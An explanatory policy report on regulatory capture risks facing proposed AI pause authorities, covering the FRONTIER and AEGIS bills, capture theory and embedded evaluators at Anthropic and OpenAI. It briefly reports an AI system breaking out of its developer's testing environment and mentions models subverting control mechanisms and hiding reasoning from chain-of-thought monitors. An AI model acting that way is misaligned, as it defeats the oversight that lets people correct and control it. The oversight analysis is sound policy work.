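# Regulatory capture risks facing independent AI pause authorities

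## What a pause authority is and who has proposed one

A pause authority is a body outside the AI companies with the power to halt the training, internal use or release of a frontier AI model, or to trigger such a halt. Regulators in other dangerous industries have long had similar powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the American market. No federal statute yet creates a body with this power over AI, but members of Congress and the head of one leading AI company proposed several designs between June and November 2026. All of them face the old problem of regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry or some other organised interest may come to steer the regulator.

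### Developers, evaluators, thresholds and halts

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Legislators need a more precise definition and tend to base it on computing power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, covers any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

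An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model, or inspects a developer's safeguards, and reports the findings. Developers have evaluators on their own staff, but the ones that matter for a pause authority work for a government agency, a nonprofit or a private auditing firm. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

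A trigger threshold is the written condition that permits or requires a halt, such as an amount of computing power, a test result or a forecast of harm. A halt is a binding order to stop or delay training, internal use or release, and its effect depends heavily on which of these it stops. During training, the developer feeds data through a model on thousands of chips for weeks or months and adjusts the model's numerical weights. A halt at this stage can keep a capability from coming into existence. During internal use, the developer's own staff use the model, often before any customer sees it, and some of that work helps build the next model. Release gives customers or the public access.

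A body that can only stop a model's release cannot prevent harm the model causes inside the company. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. An order against release would not have prevented the breakout.

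### An order from the Secretary of Commerce

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would give one official, the Secretary of Commerce, the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

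The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. After that, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

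Much of the evidence would come from private bodies that the bill calls independent verification organizations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each "very large" developer (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years) must retain one and give it unredacted materials at any time. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before acting but does not need their agreement.

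The FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on a new office. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online commentary, that office's duties would include licensing the verifiers, reviewing the bill's coverage thresholds, handling incident reports and advising on halts.

### An order from a judge

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was circulating its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among lawmakers. To halt anything, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, to order a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The evidence would come from evaluators on a Commerce Department registry. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who identified an imminent threat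 of mass casualties or very large damage would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The draft also bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The government therefore needs both Commerce and a judge to impose a halt, while a company needs to win over only Commerce to prevent one. The News International describes the judge's power as covering a model's release or use, but the bar on other agencies also covers development. If that description is exact, no federal body could stop a training run.

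The bar would matter in practice because the US government already has less targeted ways to cut off access to models. Anthropic said that access to two of its models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export-control restrictions, and that it restored access on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions. The AEGIS bar, as reported, appears broad enough to prevent a repeat. The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity clause, but it covers only restrictions that an official imposes, wholly or in substantial part, on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company can reasonably want protection from halts that officials order on a pretext, but that protection also means fewer people can act when a halt is justified.

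### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than his company's draft contains. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he took the FAA as his model and proposed that government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that presents unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, of which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* give matching accounts:

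1. Risk assessment: developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as on release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency, or a third party that the government has authorised, tests models and audits developers. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
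3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders with employee-like access check the developer's safeguards from the inside.
4. A speed limit: after a large jump in capability, a developer waits some 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency may extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.
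5. Pacing the frontier: a model that reaches a given level of capability must meet safety and security standards to match. If it does not, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he is referring to a general stop to the field. The powers in his principles apply to particular models whose risks are too high or whose safeguards are inadequate, so he can consistently support them.

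The distance between the essay and the AEGIS draft of a few weeks earlier is harder to explain. Under the essay's proposal, the authorities could stop training whenever safeguards lag behind capability, but under the draft they could act only if a catastrophe were imminent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei now wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor that leaves states free to go further in most areas, whereas the draft would override some state AI laws. Yet an Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible" and told Bloomberg that it represents proposals the company has advocated since June, according to the Bloomberg report published in The Business Times as *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

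In remarks that Common Dreams (2026) collected, Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but notes that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, which attempted none of them. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation. The essay is the later document, so Anthropic's position may have changed. How the company responds to bills in the next Congress will be better evidence of its position than either document.

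The evidence Amodei's authority would act on is also open to question. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

### Other bills, and a voluntary accord

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber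 incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The department could issue such an order only after an incident, and the order could not stop training.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would take the initial decision to pause away from officials. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. According to Common Dreams, it would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Congress itself would order the halt, and nobody would first have to produce evidence against a particular model. This would remove one opportunity for capture, but somebody would still have to judge whether a given system counts as superintelligent, and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over the regulations that end the pause.

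The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not create a pause authority. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), so auditors may examine only what the company agrees to show them and report what they find. The accord gives them no power to order a halt or compel a company to hand over a document.

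### After the November elections

None of the bills is close to becoming law. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to two House committees. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

They will do so in a changed Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to these changes, and Trahan may advance the bill without him. Democrats still lack the 60 votes normally needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds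 majorities needed to override a veto. Any pause authority created in the next two years will therefore probably need Republican votes and the signature of a president whose administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

### Why capture matters for this kind of body

Most regulatory decisions are small, and a regulator that leans towards industry does its harm gradually, but a halt is a single large decision. Amodei called his company's voluntary six-week training delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and one final order could together stop a model for 135 days, more than three times as long. Companies will spend heavily to influence such a decision because so much money is at stake. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and Bullock describes it as a trillion-dollar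 company, so a one per cent fall in its share price would wipe out $10 billion.

Few people could tell if they succeeded. The House's FRONTIER Act exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests and lets developers redact the public versions. More importantly, a captured authority would do most of its damage by failing to act, which is where the bill provides the least scrutiny. The Secretary must publish final orders, send every order to Congress within three days and defend them at a hearing or in court. If a verifier refers a dangerous model and the Secretary does nothing, there is no order to publish or defend. State attorneys general who opt in may receive referrals, but the section on emergency orders gives them no way to force the Secretary to act.

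The Commerce Department, on which both the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft rely, also faces suspicion. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A spokesman says the department followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown otherwise. Still, these allegations concern chip exports, where the department has long-established powers and many outside observers.

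Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think a captured authority could be worse than none. They warn that under Amodei's proposal companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Whether they are right depends on how much the public and other officials would relax their scrutiny once the authority had cleared a model. Either way, a mistaken clearance can be harder to reverse than a mistaken halt. A halt under the FRONTIER Act lapses within months, and the developer can seek its removal sooner. But if the authority wrongly clears a model and its weights are published or stolen, no later order can retrieve the copies.

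## What regulatory capture means and how it can be shown

In warning about a captured authority, Westover and Sheffield assume that somebody could recognise one. A pause authority that declines to halt a dangerous model may have given way to the developer, but its officials may instead have misread the evidence or judged correctly that a halt would do no good. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about what counts as capture, and an investigator would look in quite different places depending on the definition used.

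### Four theories, 1955 to 1991

People suspected regulatory capture before there were theories of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter for decades as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reprint it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* and observe that it proves rather little. It records what one interested lawyer predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

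The political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed a general theory of this kind of ageing in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger over some abuse produces a statute and a new agency, whose staff are inexperienced but at first pursue the industry aggressively. Once the public loses interest, the staff deal mainly with the companies they regulate, and eventually they protect those companies. If Bernstein is right, a pause authority would be most independent just after a frightening incident and least independent some years later, when the models might be far more capable.

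George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later writers treat his article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase. According to ProMarket (2021), his reasoning comes from Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A few producers with a great deal at stake can organise to lobby, finance campaigns and offer jobs to retiring politicians. Consumers are numerous and poorly informed, and each loses too little from a bad rule to do much about it. Stigler mostly had in mind industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out, but the same imbalance helps companies that would prefer no rule at all. It exists in frontier AI, where a handful of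 developers could each lose billions from a halt, while the whole public would share the benefit of averting a catastrophe.

Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, gave the argument a mathematical form and reached a milder result. In the model, an official sets a price and wants political support from both the industry, which prefers higher profits, and consumers, who prefer lower prices. A small cut from the profit-maximising price costs the industry almost nothing, because profit is flat at its peak, but it wins over some consumers. The official therefore never sets the price as high as the industry would like. Applied to a pause authority, this suggests that captured officials would more often order a halt that was too short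 or too narrow for the danger, such as stopping a release while internal use continued, and would seldom refuse to halt anything at all.

In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) model capture as a regulated firm rewarding agency officials for withholding information from Congress. The firm knows its own costs, Congress does not, and the agency sometimes finds out. Officials who have evidence can report it or claim to have found nothing, but they cannot fabricate it. A firm with low costs profits from Congress's ignorance, so it has a reason to reward officials for keeping quiet. If silence is worth R to the firm, and each dollar's worth of favour costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to deliver, it can offer officials favours worth up to R/(1 + λ). To keep them honest, Congress must pay at least that much for disclosure or reduce R.

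The more a developer gains by hiding a test result, the larger the reward for disclosure it can outbid. Suppose that hiding the result saves the developer $4 billion, and that each dollar's worth of favours to the regulator costs it $10 to deliver. The developer could still outbid any reward below $400 million.

### Weak and strong capture

For Carpenter and Moss, capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They use "industry" as shorthand for any group that can capture a regulator, including labour unions and activists who value safety or the environment more than the public does. On this definition, claims of industry capture and claims of advocacy capture have to meet the same standard of proof.

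Carpenter and Moss ask how badly an agency is captured and whether the public is still better off with it than without it, whereas most earlier writers asked only whether it was captured. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of their book, expresses this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and L the loss that capture causes. Compared with having no regulation, capture is weak if B − K − L is above zero and strong if it is below. An authority that prevents $20 billion of expected harm a year, at a cost of $6 billion, is still worth $4 billion a year if capture takes away $10 billion. If capture takes away $17 billion, the public would do better to abolish the authority or replace it, as the Interior Department replaced its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

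Westover and Sheffield are in effect warning of strong capture. In their case, L would include the outside scrutiny that stops once the authority has cleared a model.

How often a regulator gives way is different from how much the public loses. Moss and Carpenter expect the two to be correlated in practice. They may not be for a pause authority, since nearly all its value may lie in two or three decisions. Its officials could resist developers for years, give way once, and leave the public worse off than if the authority had never existed.

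Older theories focused on rules that protect established companies from competition. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades is what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. An example would be an authority that doesn't halt a dangerous model because the developer urged it not to.

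### A test with three parts

Carpenter and Moss would have anyone who alleges capture do three things:

1. Offer a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public interest required that other people could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from the public interest, so described, and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

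Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the law itself, as passed by Congress, signed by the President and upheld by the courts, could serve as a standard for the public interest. An investigator would then need only the statute's own condition for a halt, not a personal theory of the good. But this standard fails if an interested party wrote the statute. Anthropic drafted the AEGIS Act. If Congress enacted it and the Commerce Department applied it to the letter, the department would meet this standard however much the text favoured the company. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, notes that Carpenter separates capture of the statute from capture of the agency. Statutory intent can be used to judge only the agency. Judging the statute requires a standard from outside it, such as an estimate of costs and benefits.

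A shift in policy will also be hard to show. A new authority has no earlier record, so the investigator has to compare its decisions with what a neutral body would have done. The definition also requires regulation to depart from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", but a pause authority may rule on only a few pauses in a decade. The evidence would have to come largely from its smaller decisions, such as extra time granted to developers, inspections that officials never requested and thresholds that were gradually raised.

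Intent is the hardest element to show. It is not enough to show that a developer gained or had a motive, since every developer has a motive to avoid a halt. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they believe that false alarms are currently far more common. That trade-off is reasonable for scholars but less clearly right for a congressional committee that has to decide whether to investigate or replace a pause authority while a dangerous model is in training. Carpenter and Moss also accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data.

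### What a single refusal shows

Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose that a neutral body orders a halt whenever

p·H > C

where p is the chance that the halt averts the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of halting. The chance p is usually smaller than the chance that the model does the harm, because a halt can fail. The weights may already have leaked, or a rival may be about to train something similar.

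Suppose p is 2%, H is $500 billion and C is $5 billion, of which the developer bears $4 billion. The expected benefit of a halt, pH, is $10 billion. This exceeds the $5 billion cost, so the neutral body orders the halt. Another body gives the developer's loss an added weight of 2. It counts the cost as $5 billion plus twice $4 billion, or $13 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion benefit, so it does not order the halt. Its decision leaves the public $5 billion worse off in expectation.

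An outsider, however, sees only the refusal. If p is really 0.5%, the halt is worth $2.5 billion, which is less than its $5 billion cost. The refusal is then correct, and the bias makes no difference because the neutral body would also refuse.

Advocacy capture discounts C, whereas industry capture adds a weight to it. Suppose a body captured by safety advocates counts only $2 billion of the $5 billion cost. At p = 0.5%, it orders a halt because the $2.5 billion benefit exceeds the cost it counts, but society pays the full $5 billion.

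| Body | Cost it counts | Halts if p exceeds | At p = 0.5% | At p = 2% | At p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $5bn | 1% | No halt | Halt | Halt |
| Biased towards the developer | $13bn | 2.6% | No halt | No halt | Halt |
| Biased towards safety advocates | $2bn | 0.4% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The bias towards the developer changes the outcome only when p lies between 1% and 2.6%. Below that range every refusal is correct, and above it even the biased body orders the halt, so neither a refusal nor a halt by itself shows whether the body is captured. An investigator also needs an estimate of p made at the time of the decision by someone outside the body under suspicion. Such estimates are likely to be poor for frontier AI because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate them. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of four, with one estimating 0.5%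 and the other 2%.

A special interest can also influence the officials' estimate of p without affecting how they weigh the costs. Suppose that a developer's unreported tests support an estimate of 2%, but the officials see only the results that support 0.5%. They weigh the costs fairly, refuse the halt, and give written reasons that look impeccable. If the developer withheld the tests to get that result, and does so regularly, this is capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, even though no official did anything wrong.

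The inequality is a model of the public interest that is open to challenge. Critics could object that it treats a small chance of an enormous loss like any other gamble, or that it ignores who bears the loss. Either objection might change the verdict on a particular refusal. But the inequality gives critics a definite claim to dispute, which most accusations of capture lack.

### Error, bribery and honest agreement

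Officials who misjudge p without outside influence are mistaken rather than captured, however bad the consequences. Honest errors should include both needless halts and failures to halt when necessary. A run of errors that all favour developers deserves investigation, but it does not prove capture, because the officials may simply be timid.

Bribery is one means of capture, but either can exist without the other. An official who sells a single ruling commits a crime, but capture requires a consistent pattern. Companies can also capture a regulator legally, by contributing to campaigns, offering the prospect of a job, or threatening political or legal retaliation. Moss and Carpenter think that buying regulators outright is the exception in the United States and that tacit bargains are much more typical.

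Honest agreement is the hardest to tell from capture, because in both cases the regulator does what the industry wanted. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2013) lists several innocent explanations, including that the interests of the industry and the public may coincide on the point at issue. They did in a supposedly classic case of capture, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. Later scholars concluded that established stations had quietly arranged the refusal to keep out competitors, but the historians David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found no sign of improper pressure. Every major group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers.

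The scholars were wrong to infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it, a method Stigler had recommended. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, even when the rule is good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favour large companies, which can bear the costs more easily.

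Elected politicians may also want what the industry wants. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many commentators called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a textbook captured agency. Christopher Carrigan found real industry influence, but also that voters and legislators had pushed the agency in the same direction and given it aims that were hard to reconcile. Similarly, if a pause authority sat inside the Commerce Department, a Secretary might decline to halt a model because the President had campaigned against restrictions on AI. That may be a terrible decision, but it is capture only if the developers or another special interest worked to bring it about and succeeded.

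It is unclear whether any agency meets such high standards. Carpenter and Moss's best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it. In 1975 a senior Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the industries they supervised. But Carpenter and Moss say that even in the Board's case it is still hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the result.

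### The evidence on AI policy

For AI, most of the evidence so far is expert opinion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. Most were American, with a few from the European Union and Britain, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then presented a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers independently coded the anonymised transcripts.

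Agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and remedies that policymakers discuss, came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and information management in 9. The social or technical status of company figures and influence through the media each came up in 7. Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors. One of the three doubted that developers were doing this yet because they had not successfully commercialised their products, a reason that now looks outdated.

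Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against calling it captured while the debates continue. Their definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's. It requires that industry influence lead to an outcome against the public interest, but not proof that the industry intended it. But the interviewees did not agree on what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, had wide support.

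The counts reflect what a small group of informed outsiders thought of after reading a list of possible answers, not how often companies used each method or whether it worked. Wei and colleagues left out current employees of the developers, which avoided some self-serving testimony but also excluded the witnesses who know most about intent. No general-purpose AI rules were then in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the interviewees could say little about how regulators behave once they have power. The study is more useful for understanding how a law such as the AEGIS draft is written than how an authority enforcing it might behave.

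Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which few authors have described in detail. The paper sets out the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Olson's reasoning about small groups with large stakes lends the warning some support. Exposure to capture is a reason to design an authority carefully, but it does not show that any particular body has been captured. Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition fits a developer that wants its rival halted better than it fits a safety campaigner who wants every developer halted and stands to make no money from it.

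Some later authors draw more radical conclusions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written specially for them, and would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm, which judges develop case by case. This resembles the step from capture to deregulation that Carpenter and Moss criticise in Stigler's followers. The step is especially doubtful for a halt, because damages awarded after a catastrophe come too late to prevent it. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want AI governance to confront capitalist interests rather than accommodate them. They direct the charge of "capitalist capture" at a whole economic order, so the three-part test, which requires evidence of who acted and what changed as a result, is hard to apply to it.

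*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, contains the largest collection of examples. The researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This is much more systematic than collecting anecdotes, and it gives later investigators a starting point. But a case can fit a pattern even if the company didn't change any policy, and the researchers chose events where lobbying was bound to be heavy. To show that any of the 249 cases was capture, an investigator would still have to show what officials would have decided without the company's involvement.

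## Depending on developers for models and information

Even officials who weigh a halt fairly can reach the answer a developer wants if the developer controls what they know about the danger. A food inspector can buy the product in a shop, but nobody outside a frontier developer can run an unreleased model without the developer's help. Access dependence is a regulator's or evaluator's reliance on developers for the models, data and documents it needs to assess those developers. The evidence so far comes from the nonprofits and government institutes that already test frontier models.

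### Why an evaluator might go easy

The developer holds the model's weights, the computers that run it and the logs of what it has done. Anyone can pay to use and test a released model. But a pause authority would also need to see models that only the developer's staff use, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It could do so only because all four companies agreed to take part.

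A developer that controls access can refuse it, delay it until just before a release, limit it to a few models and a few staff, or withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Even if the developer never does or threatens any of this, an evaluator that hopes to examine the next model has a reason to word its findings gently.

How strong that reason is depends on three quantities. Let V be the value the evaluator places on future access, d the amount by which a severe report raises its chance of losing that access, and B the value it places on publishing the severe report rather than a mild one. It softens the report if

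d·V > B

If V is 100 and B is 20, the evaluator softens its report whenever it thinks a severe one would raise the risk of exclusion, d, by more than 20 percentage points. The evaluator has to guess at this increase, so a developer with no thought of retaliating may still receive a mild report. A law that guaranteed access would bring d close to zero. An evaluator that works with several developers is also less likely to soften its reports, because it has less to lose from any one of them.

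An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence, among other things, and Clubic, a French technology site, reports that this rules out both financial and operational dependence on the company. But an evaluator that works in Anthropic's office and on its hardware can hardly avoid some operational dependence.

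### METR's placement at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. The company says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend.

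The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share them after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The fear is reasonable, because METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But architecture can also greatly affect a model's risk. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would miss more, and Anthropic would decide whether the evaluators needed to know about the design.

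Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. These are generous terms, and so far only METR has them. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
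2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and CNA reports that Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic can defend starting newcomers in the lowest tier, because it needs to learn whether they can keep secrets and do the work. But Anthropic will also decide whether SecureBio's criticism appears and whether SecureBio moves up a tier, which gives SecureBio a clear incentive to be mild, whatever Anthropic intends.

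The terms of METR's placement have not yet had a hard public test. METR published reviews of two other parts of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it describes both as external. Its embedded team works separately from METR colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects, so the reviews may not have drawn on the placement at all. A better test will come when the team finds something that Anthropic strongly wants to keep private.

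### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants in what OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as a pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assignment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

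METR's assignment appears to be the broadest. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model's attempts at tasks earn rewards. Goodfire's assignment is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

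Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A pause authority with power over training and internal use would need the results that Transluce must leave out of its public report. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a verifier that concluded an internal model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

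Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The more troubling restriction is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

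Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor during a training run. Apollo must find evidence of this in records it has permission to see, or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the account. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees would want to make a serious complaint if OpenAI had to be involved first.

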